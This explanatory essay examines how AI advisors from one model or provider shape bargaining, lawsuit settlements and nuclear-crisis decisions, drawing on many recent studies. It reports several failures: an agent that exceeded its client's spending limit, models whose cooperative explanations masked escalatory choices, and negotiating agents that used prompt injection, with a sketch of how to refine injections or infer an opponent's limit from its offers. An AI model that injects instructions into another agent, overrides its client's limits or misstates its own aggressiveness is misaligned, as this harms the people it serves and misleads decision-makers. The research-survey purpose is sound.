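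A buyer who knew the seller's limit could offer $61 and refuse to go higher, so the seller has good reason to hide it. But if the seller insists on $90 and the buyer claims to have only $70, they may give up on a deal that would have helped both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no voluntary procedure can generally secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

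### How a shared idea of the fair price works

Suppose the buyer and the seller of a bicycle consult copies of one model, and both copies aim for an even split. Neither can calculate the midpoint between the clients' limits, because each has only its own client's limit. But both can read the same listings for similar bicycles and estimate a normal price of $80. The buyer opens at $75, the seller asks for $85, and they settle at $80 within a round or two. If the buyer's advisor had estimated $70 and the seller's $90, both clients would have had reason to hold out for a better price.

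Advisors built from similar models can agree on an estimate and both be wrong. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 and a buyer will pay no more than $100. If both advisors mistakenly put the normal price at $90, the seller will probably get about $30 of the $40 between those limits. The buyer has no warning that the price is too high, because it matches the advice. A larger shared error can prevent the sale altogether. If both advisors estimate $50, the buyer may refuse to pay more, and the seller can't accept that little.

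In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured how copies of the same model divide the gains when they bargain with each other. A supplier and a retailer negotiated over a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. The researchers gave nine models the same instructions. On average, the retailer got 40% of the gains between copies of OpenAI's models, 50% between copies of Google's and 70% between copies of Alibaba's Qwen models. With those shares, the buyer in the bicycle sale would pay $84, $80 and $72.

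An even split was not necessarily the neutral result in this experiment. The prompts also stated how costly delay was to each side, and an impatient negotiator should accept worse terms. In Ariel Rubinstein's classic model of alternating offers, a buyer who makes the first offer gets the share

(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B δ_S)

where δ_B and δ_S are the buyer's and seller's discount factors. If both are 0.9, the buyer gets 53%. If the buyer's falls to 0.4, the buyer gets 16%. Averaged over the experiment's four combinations of discount factors, with each side going first half the time, the model gives buyers about 43%. By this standard OpenAI's models were close to neutral and Qwen's strongly favored buyers. The standard is only approximate, since Rubinstein's model has no private information, and knowing the demand should help the buyer.

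The copies reached agreement in 98.9% of these negotiations, taking about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium.

Models' bargaining habits also vary with the setting. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people and found that the models tended to anchor at the extremes of the possible price range, however strong or weak their position was. By contrast, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents made cautious, generous offers when trading colored chips. They sometimes offered five chips for one, whereas people's offers clustered around equal numbers. These are older models, but the contrast suggests that a client can't assume an advisor's bias in one kind of negotiation will carry over to another.

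### Copies and mixed pairs in one tournament

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself. All 25 combinations bargained over the same 600 products. Some price suited both sides for 400 of the products, while the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum for the other 200. The seller posted the first price, and the pair had up to ten rounds to reach a deal.

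The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains when they reached a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller uses a copy | Seller uses another model (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 32% | 33% to 62% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 37% | 29% to 58% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 39% | 20% to 47% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 49% | 23% to 40% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30% | 12% to 37% |

Averaged over all five models, the buyer's share was 37% whether the seller used a copy of the buyer's model or a different one. Mixing models therefore didn't favor buyers or sellers as a group, but it made individual results much more unequal. In the bicycle sale, copies would have settled on prices between about $81 and $88, while different models would have settled between about $75 and $95.

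Some clients gained when the other side used the same model, and others lost. Buyers with DeepSeek-V3 did better against a copy of it than against any other model, but buyers with o3, the strongest negotiator in the tournament, did worst against a copy. A client with the best model would therefore prefer an opponent who uses a different one.

When a deal was possible, copies of the same model closed it 95.4% of the time and different models 93.5%. The difference is small, and with only five models it may not hold more generally.

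Copies of the same model split the gains unequally despite having equal ability. The seller had the advantage of naming the first price, and o3 exploited it most, opening at about three times its limit price while the other models opened at about twice theirs. When two copies of o3 negotiated, the seller kept 68% of the gains.

The most serious mismatches occurred when no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Neither did so against any other buyer, including a copy of itself. Using the same model on both sides would therefore have protected these sellers, but so would pairing them with any buyer other than o3.

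### What a weaker negotiator costs

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports on experiments with AI agents in retail price negotiations. Compared with negotiations between equally capable agents, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The two losses may be closer in dollars than in percentages, because the first is a share of the price and the second a share of the profit. If a shop buys a phone for $860 and sells it for $1,000, a $20 discount is 2% of the price and about 14% of the profit.

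Two parties who both say they use Claude or ChatGPT may not be evenly matched, because models from one provider can differ in bargaining ability. When Liang and Xu had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargain with the weaker GPT-5-mini, swapping which model was the seller moved the split by about 17 percentage points. They also recount that in Project Deal, Anthropic's market for its employees' real belongings, the more capable Claude agents sold for more and bought for less.

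When models from different providers negotiated, capability poorly predicted how they split the gains. Swapping the roles of two providers' best models moved the split by 7 to 18 points. Qwen's best model was highly capable but got only 27% of the gains when selling to OpenAI's and Google's best models.

People who negotiate without AI can also be outmatched. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with business students at the end of a negotiation course and took 60.3% of the gains. But in a seven-issue job negotiation, for which the students had extra coaching, they got 53.8%, a lead that was not statistically significant.

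This evidence supports one benefit of similar advisors: neither side faces a much better negotiator. But the benefit comes from equal skill, which two different models can also have. Equal skill doesn't help if both models negotiate badly. In Liang and Xu's experiment, copies of the three weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while copies of the three strongest never did.

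### Why AI bargaining was no more uniform than human bargaining

Deals may not become more alike when many people delegate bargaining to a few models. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that bought and sold a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated the same sale directly.

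The results seem to have varied mainly because the prompts differed. The text of the prompts accounted for about 63% of the variation, and participants' measured traits, such as personality and gender, for about 17%. All participants had the same goal, because their bonus depended on how much their agents gained. The differences therefore came largely from how well people instructed their agents, a skill that Imas and colleagues call machine fluency.

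Human bargaining was already fairly uniform. According to Bronevetsky's notes on a talk about the study (2026), people most often split the gains equally. An agent told to be tough may follow that custom less often than its owner would face to face.

Imas and colleagues found that changing the model made little difference, whereas Liang and Xu found large differences between providers. Differences between models were easier to see in Liang and Xu's experiment because they gave every model the same instructions. Even there, the levels of patience stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. In both studies, what the client told the model mattered more than which model the client used.

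The MIT competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence of which instructions work. Its 278 participants wrote prompts for 451 agents, which held 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job contract. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and dominance (such as firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

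Agents with warm prompts earned more overall because they reached more deals, although they earned less per deal in the rental and job negotiations. Agents with dominant prompts were less likely to reach a deal but got better terms when they did. A client using a dominant prompt could therefore get better terms than a client using the same model with a warm prompt, at the risk of losing the deal.

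Two parties with the same model are evenly matched only if their instructions are equally good, but Bronevetsky's notes suggest that results may depend less on how clients phrase their instructions as developers train models specifically to negotiate. Deals would then become more uniform, and any bias in the model would affect them more.

### When different ideas of fairness prevent a deal

Advisors may also disagree about which deal is fair. Suppose two firms must each choose one of two contracts for a joint project and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

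| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Contract B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An advisor that maximises the firms' total gain recommends contract A, which is worth 5 in total instead of 4. An advisor that maximises the smaller of the two gains recommends contract B, which gives the worse-off firm 2 instead of 1. An advisor that follows the mathematician John Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains, recommends choosing between the contracts by tossing a coin that both firms can see. The firms' average gains are then 3 and 1.5, and the product is 4.5 instead of the 4 that either contract gives. Each rule is reasonable, but if the firms' advisors follow different ones and neither gives way, both firms get nothing.

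Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. They trained simple learning agents separately and then had them play together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, pairs that followed the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different ideas did much worse.

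Sharing a model could prevent such failures, because copies are more likely to apply the same rule. But the rule also determines who benefits. The first firm would like both advisors to maximise the total, while the second would like them to protect the worse-off party. Each firm would prefer a shared model only if it expects to like the model's rule, or if the alternative is no deal.

Stastny and colleagues also tested agents that could switch between rules. These agents failed to agree only when they had no rule in common. However, a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's rule. Each firm therefore has a reason to choose a rigid advisor, and if both do, they may again fail to agree.

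Unlike the learning agents in these experiments, language models can discuss their differences. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, different models still closed 93.5% of the possible deals. A sale with a single price is also an easier test than a contract with several terms, because it leaves less room for this kind of disagreement. In the bicycle sale, the gains add up to $40 at every price between the limits, so a rule that maximizes the total doesn't favor any of those prices.

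Two copies of the same model can also miss a deal that would be better for both sides. Zhu and colleagues had copies negotiate a job offer with several terms, in which both sides could gain by trading what mattered less to them for what mattered more. On a scale where 1 means the pair found all the available gains, human pairs averaged 0.874, copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960 and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800. Adding steps in which the model tracked both sides' interests and planned its tactics raised the Claude Opus 4.5 score to 0.903. If both sides' advisors overlook the same trade, both sides get a worse deal than they could have.

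### Settling a lawsuit

In a lawsuit, the parties' limits depend on their forecasts of the trial. Suppose a plaintiff claims $1 million and each side would spend $100,000 on a trial. If the plaintiff expects to win with probability p₁, it should accept any settlement above p₁ × $1 million minus its own costs. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at p₂, it should pay up to p₂ × $1 million plus its own costs. A settlement is possible if

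(p₁ − p₂) × claim ≤ the two sides' combined costs

Suppose a plaintiff sues for $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If the plaintiff expects a 70% chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 40%, the plaintiff wants at least $600,000 and the defendant will pay at most $500,000, so they go to court. If both rely on one advisor's forecast of 55%, they can settle anywhere between $450,000 and $650,000 and avoid the cost of a trial. But if the plaintiff's real chance is 35%, a trial would cost the defendant only $450,000 on average, including legal costs, and a settlement of $550,000 would cost it $100,000 more.

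A shared bias could also widen the gap between the two sides' estimates. The models in Spiro's forecasting study tended to overestimate the probability of "yes". Suppose both sides consult the same model, the plaintiff's real chance of winning is 50%, and the bias is 10 percentage points. Each side asks whether it will win and is told 60%, so the defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 40% chance. The plaintiff then wants at least $500,000 and the defendant will pay at most $500,000, so they can settle only at that amount. A slightly larger bias would make settlement impossible.

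These are predictions from a simple model. The experiments above covered sales, supply contracts, rents and job offers, not lawsuits, where people also have private evidence and lawyers to question a forecast. An AI mediator could help by giving both sides the same forecast in response to the same question. But it would also have to learn limits that each side wants to hide, whereas the mediators in *CoopEval* worked in games with known payoffs.

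### One provider on both sides

If both parties in a negotiation use the same provider, the provider may hold both limit prices. In the bicycle sale, if the seller's $60 limit leaked to the buyer, the price could fall from $80 to $61 and the seller's gain from $20 to $1. RealPage's pooling of landlords' data raised a similar problem, but knowing a single limit price is worth more to an opponent than knowing one more rent is to a competing landlord.

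An agent may also reveal its client's position. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some agents in the MIT competition used prompt injection, slipping instructions for the opposing agent into a message. Others had instructions to conceal their strategy. A party that uses the same model as its opponent can test such messages on its own copy until one works.

Access to the same model could even help a party estimate a limit that nobody has leaked. Bergemann and colleagues define a seller's concession rate *c* as the share of the distance between its asking price and its limit that it gives up in one round. If the asking price falls from p₁ to p₂, the limit is therefore

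p₁ − (p₁ − p₂) / c

As a seller, o3 had an average concession rate of 0.55. A buyer who knew this and saw the asking price fall from $100 to $78 would calculate the seller's limit as 100 − 22/0.55 = $60. The buyer could estimate the rate by running practice negotiations between copies of the model. The result would be rough because the rate varies between negotiations; a rate of 0.4, for example, would imply a limit of $45. A seller can protect itself by varying its concessions, but confidentiality rules would not prevent such estimates, since the buyer uses only the seller's open offers.

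A provider could also favor one client over another. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. If the suppliers also used Pactum's agents, Pactum would have a commercial reason to favor its largest customer. Favoritism would be hard to notice, because any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum leaves both parties better off than no deal. An auditor could look for it by running the same negotiation repeatedly with the two clients' identities swapped.

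A provider can treat clients unequally without intending to favor any of them. If it sells its best model only to clients who pay more, they gain an advantage over its other clients, and a model that leans towards buyers harms every seller who uses it. Experiments have documented both effects, as well as agents that ignore their clients' limits. In one case described by Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. None of these experiments tested whether providers leak clients' limits or deliberately favor some clients, so concern about those two risks is based on what providers could do and might gain.

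The American Bar Association's Model Rules restrict when a lawyer may represent both sides. A lawyer may not represent opposing parties in the same lawsuit, even if both consent. In a negotiation, a lawyer can sometimes act for both parties with their informed consent, but not if the parties' interests are fundamentally opposed. One lawyer's conflict of interest generally extends to other lawyers in the same firm.

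If the rule about colleagues applied to AI, two copies from one provider could not advise opponents, even in separate conversations. That would be very strict for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. Colleagues in a law firm share the firm's income and can discuss their clients, but two isolated copies can't exchange information, and a provider that charges a flat subscription earns the same whoever gets the better deal.

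The comparison with lawyers fits better if one running system sees both sides' files, or if the provider's income depends on the terms of the deal. Rules against those arrangements would reduce the risk of leaks and favoritism, but they would not correct a price estimate that both copies get wrong. The parties would need a less similar advisor or independent evidence to correct it, such as the data on off-market deals that saved the penthouse sale.

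## Advice to rival states in a crisis

Bad advice can do far more harm to rival states than to a buyer or a seller. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a nuclear crisis, AI would therefore act mainly as an advisor, shaping the assessments and options that leaders see.

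### How a shared tendency builds up

Suppose North and South are rival states with a disputed border, and each asks a copy of the same model how many troops to send there. The model tends to escalate, recommending one and a half times as many troops as the rival last sent.

1. North sends 10,000 troops for an exercise. South's advisor warns that the exercise could be cover for an attack, so South sends 15,000.
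2. North's advisor treats the larger force as a sign that South may attack, so North sends 22,500. South answers with 33,750.
3. North sends about 51,000 troops, and South about 76,000.

Neither state wanted a war, but each side's move confirmed the other's fear. North could ask its own copy of the model to predict South's next move, and the prediction would probably be right, because South is following the same model's advice. North might then conclude that South had been planning to attack.

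The table compares this with two other cases. In the first, both states use a cautious model that recommends half as many troops as the rival last sent. In the second, North uses the cautious model and South uses the escalating one. Each cell gives North's troops, then South's.

| Round | Both advisors escalate | Both are cautious | Only South's advisor escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10,000, 15,000 | 10,000, 5,000 | 10,000, 15,000 |
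| **2** | 22,500, 33,750 | 2,500, 1,250 | 7,500, 11,250 |
| **3** | 50,625, 75,938 | 625, 313 | 5,625, 8,438 |

If North's advisor multiplies the rival's last move by m_N and South's by m_S, the crisis grows when

m_N × m_S > 1

The product is 2.25 with two escalating advisors, 0.25 with two cautious ones and 0.75 with one of each. Sharing a model therefore makes the outcome more extreme, in either direction. With one escalating and one cautious advisor, the crisis subsides, but North has fewer troops than South in every round and may decide to replace its cautious advisor. Two unrelated models that both escalate would produce the same spiral as two copies of one model.

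This is a simplified version of Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races. Real advisors don't follow a fixed multiple, and leaders can reject their advice.

Similar advisors can also make a conflict less likely to start. Suppose a ship's anchor accidentally cuts an undersea cable that both countries use, and each state's advisor has a 10% chance of wrongly blaming the rival. Correlated errors make it more likely that both advisors are wrong, but less likely that at least one is. With a correlation of 0.8, at least one advisor blames the rival 11.8% of the time, compared with 19% if the errors are independent. Similar advisors are therefore safer if a single false accusation is enough to start a conflict, but more dangerous if one calm government can usually prevent it.

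### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the rival's choice, and this action could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one to represent an accident, and the rival could not tell that it was unintended.

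In all 21 of Payne's games, at least one side used nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert, and in 95% of games both sides did. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The models' most accommodating action was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme nuclear actions into full nuclear war.

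In these games, the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above. This fits the spiral in the troop example, although most of the games were between different models.

Payne also reports that 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. That figure may be too high because it appears to count every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale, which ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. Some of these games may therefore have involved threats but no nuclear explosion.

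In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four games against other models. With one, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. An advisor that seems cautious in tests without a deadline could therefore recommend a nuclear strike as time runs out. If both states used it and faced the same deadline, both might receive that advice at once. The games did not test this, because the only one between two copies of GPT-5.2 had no deadline.

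### Copies compared with different models

Eighteen of Payne's games were between different models. Only three were between copies, one for each model.

| Pairing | Crisis | First nuclear move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of Claude** | Rising power against declining power, no deadline | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| **Two copies of GPT-5.2** | Test of a state's commitment to its allies, no deadline | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
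| **Two copies of Gemini** | Crisis with a deadline | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Payne's averages imply that games between different models lasted about 21 turns without a deadline and 11 with one. The two copies of Claude reached a decisive result much sooner. Payne suggests that each believed the other's threats and responded by escalating. The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling and played until the 40-turn limit.

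These results fit the prediction that sharing a model makes outcomes more extreme. But each model played only one game against a copy of itself, and each of these games used a different crisis, so the crisis could explain the differences.

Payne compares three pairings in the crisis over allies. Two copies of GPT-5.2 stopped at nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude instead of a copy of itself, the crisis escalated much further, to a nuclear attack on a military base in the rival's homeland. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis reached a threat to destroy cities. Each of these results comes from a single game.

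GPT-5.2's defeats in games without a deadline show why a state might not want a cautious advisor unless its rival has one too. Under Payne's rules, a restrained player lost territory to a more aggressive one. Both states would be safer if both used the cautious model, but each could gain by secretly switching to a more aggressive one.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of shared models on the outcome of a crisis. To isolate it, researchers would have to run the same simulated crisis many times, both with copies of one model on opposing sides and with different models. If 50% of games between different models and 70% of games between copies led to nuclear use, researchers would need about 93 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

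### Earlier and larger wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days. Each nation could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all of them showed some escalation. Most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. The nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

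All eight nations in a simulation ran on the same model, with different goals and histories. The results therefore describe what happens when every state shares an advisor, but the simulation did not include a mixture of models for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and barely took account of differences between opponents. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

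*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on four crisis exercises that students had already completed, using the same briefings and options. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with one another was 0.41. They agreed less in the second round, as the situations grew more complicated. If rival states used different models, the advice they received might therefore start out fairly similar and then diverge.

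Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices also became more severe, so some of the increase was probably a response to events. But the models' explanations mostly emphasised cooperation and stability. A leader who read only the explanation could underestimate how aggressive the recommended action was.

### Different advice to different capitals

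*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' advice depends on which country asks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI gave seven models 400 scenarios and varied the country names, producing more than 66,000 questions. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to Russia, China or India.

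CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* also lists France, in a summary of the findings, among the countries that received more escalatory advice than Russia or China. The main pattern held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that applied to all five main countries, so differences between the scenarios are unlikely to explain it.

One model can therefore give opponents consistently different advice. In the troop example, the model might advise South to respond with 1.5 times the rival's last move and North with 0.5 times. The crisis would then develop exactly as if the two states had different models. Knowing that both states use the same model isn't enough to predict whether they will get the same advice.

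The direction of the difference also depends on the question and the models. The 2026 benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI posed 151 scenarios to eight newer models. In the escalation scenarios, it measured how often each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. The table gives the rates for several pairs of rivals.

| Rivals | Average of eight models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
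| **United States, Russia** | 9.6%, 16.9% | 8.2%, 10.8% | 12.6%, 28.1% |
| **United States, China** | 9.6%, 12.3% | 8.2%, 9.2% | 12.6%, 19.6% |
| **India, Pakistan** | 11.2%, 19.9% | 8.9%, 16.2% | 16.3%, 34.6% |
| **United States, North Korea** | 9.6%, 31.1% | 8.2%, 13.8% | 12.6%, 55.0% |

In the newer benchmark, the United States received the least escalatory advice, whereas in the 2025 benchmark it was among the countries that received the most escalatory advice. These results don't contradict each other, because the newer benchmark counts only nuclear options and uses different scenarios. Nearly all of the nuclear options that models recommended were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers.

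Jensen and colleagues caution that advice can differ between countries without being biased. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an accurate advisor might recommend nuclear threats to Pakistan more often than to India. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers to China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But an advisor could also exaggerate such differences, and there is no agreed correct answer to compare its advice with.

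The advice may differ even more if the rival states use different languages. The researchers cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two governments that consult the same model in their own languages could therefore receive different advice even if they describe the crisis in the same way.

The models often gave different answers even to identical questions. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asks only once may therefore mistake a chance answer for one the model gives consistently.

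The models also differed from one another. Their overall rate of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their answers to the escalation questions. A model's country of origin was a poor predictor of how often it recommended nuclear options. The two models with the highest rates, GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which had the lowest.

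### Whether the scenarios cause the escalation

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, obtained much calmer results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their wargame, AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and there was neither a war nor a nuclear demonstration.

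In the first two versions, the players set their own goals. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed. They suggest that escalation may come from the goals in a game rather than from the models, but they present this as a hypothesis because they ran each version only a few times. Their players could propose any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. Either this freedom or the difference in goals could explain why their early games were calmer than Payne's.

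Payne's rules partly support this objection. In each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Leaders also read in their briefings that they could lose their allies or even their government if they backed down. A player who conceded would usually just lose territory. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of how they would advise a state in a crisis where a compromise could benefit both sides.

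But the scenario can't explain everything, because different models behaved differently in the same crisis in Payne's games, and the rate of nuclear recommendations in the 2026 benchmark varied widely between models that received the same questions. In that benchmark, adding alarming sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

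The objection is also only partly reassuring, because real governments have goals and deadlines. A government in a border dispute might well ask its advisor how to win. In League and Dawson's third version, only Red had such an instruction, and that was enough to lead to nuclear use. Two governments using the same restrained model could therefore still face a dangerous crisis if one of them gave it an aggressive goal.

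League and Dawson warn that running a model many times measures its behaviour precisely but doesn't remove its bias. A government that tests its plans by having one model play both sides faces the same problem. It would learn how the model responds to itself, and a rival with a different advisor could badly surprise it.

### Reducing escalation with simple instructions

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small open model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight nations. They ran each version ten times and scored escalation by adding 60 points for a nuclear attack and subtracting points for peaceful actions.

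| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6.37 | |
| **Think about balancing goals and risks before acting** | 4.61 | 28% |
| **Think about ways to de-escalate before acting** | 2.76 | 57% |
| **Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5** | 3.96 | 38% |
| **Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01** | 3.33 | 48% |

A roughly 50-word summary of escalation research reduced the score by only 8%. With an instruction to think about de-escalation, no nation took nuclear action in any run. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

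The instructions did not stop escalation completely. On the last simulated day, the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it. The experiment also used only one small model, which had less safety training than most commercial models.

More importantly for rival states, all eight nations received each change at the same time, whereas a real government can change only its own advisor's instructions. In the troop example, suppose North's instructions lower its advisor's multiple from 1.5 to 0.6. If South's advisor has a multiple of 1.5, the product is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the crisis slowly subsides. If South's advisor has a multiple of 2, the product is 1.2, and the crisis continues to grow.

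If both governments used the same company's service, that company could reduce escalation on both sides with one change. A faulty update could also make both advisors more aggressive at once. Governments that run their own copies of a model would not receive either change automatically.

### Related models in opposing armed forces

The U.S. government already uses language models for official work. CSIS names the State Department's StateChat and the Defense Department's NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, and Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 report that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning. These examples don't show that a rival state uses a related tool.

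Some public evidence indicates that people working for the Chinese and American militaries have had access to AI models from the same family, though it does not establish that both militaries rely on them for advice in a crisis. In November 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that researchers, some of them at institutes linked to the Chinese military, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, to build ChatBIT, a tool intended for military intelligence work. Days later, Meta said it was making Llama available to American defence agencies and contractors.

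Chinese companies have allegedly distilled American models, which could create another link between the two countries' AI advisors even if each military bought only domestic products. However, related models can give very different advice. In the 2025 benchmark, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force much more often than the larger. Two militaries that start from the same weights would probably also add their own training, documents and instructions, which could make their advisors less alike.
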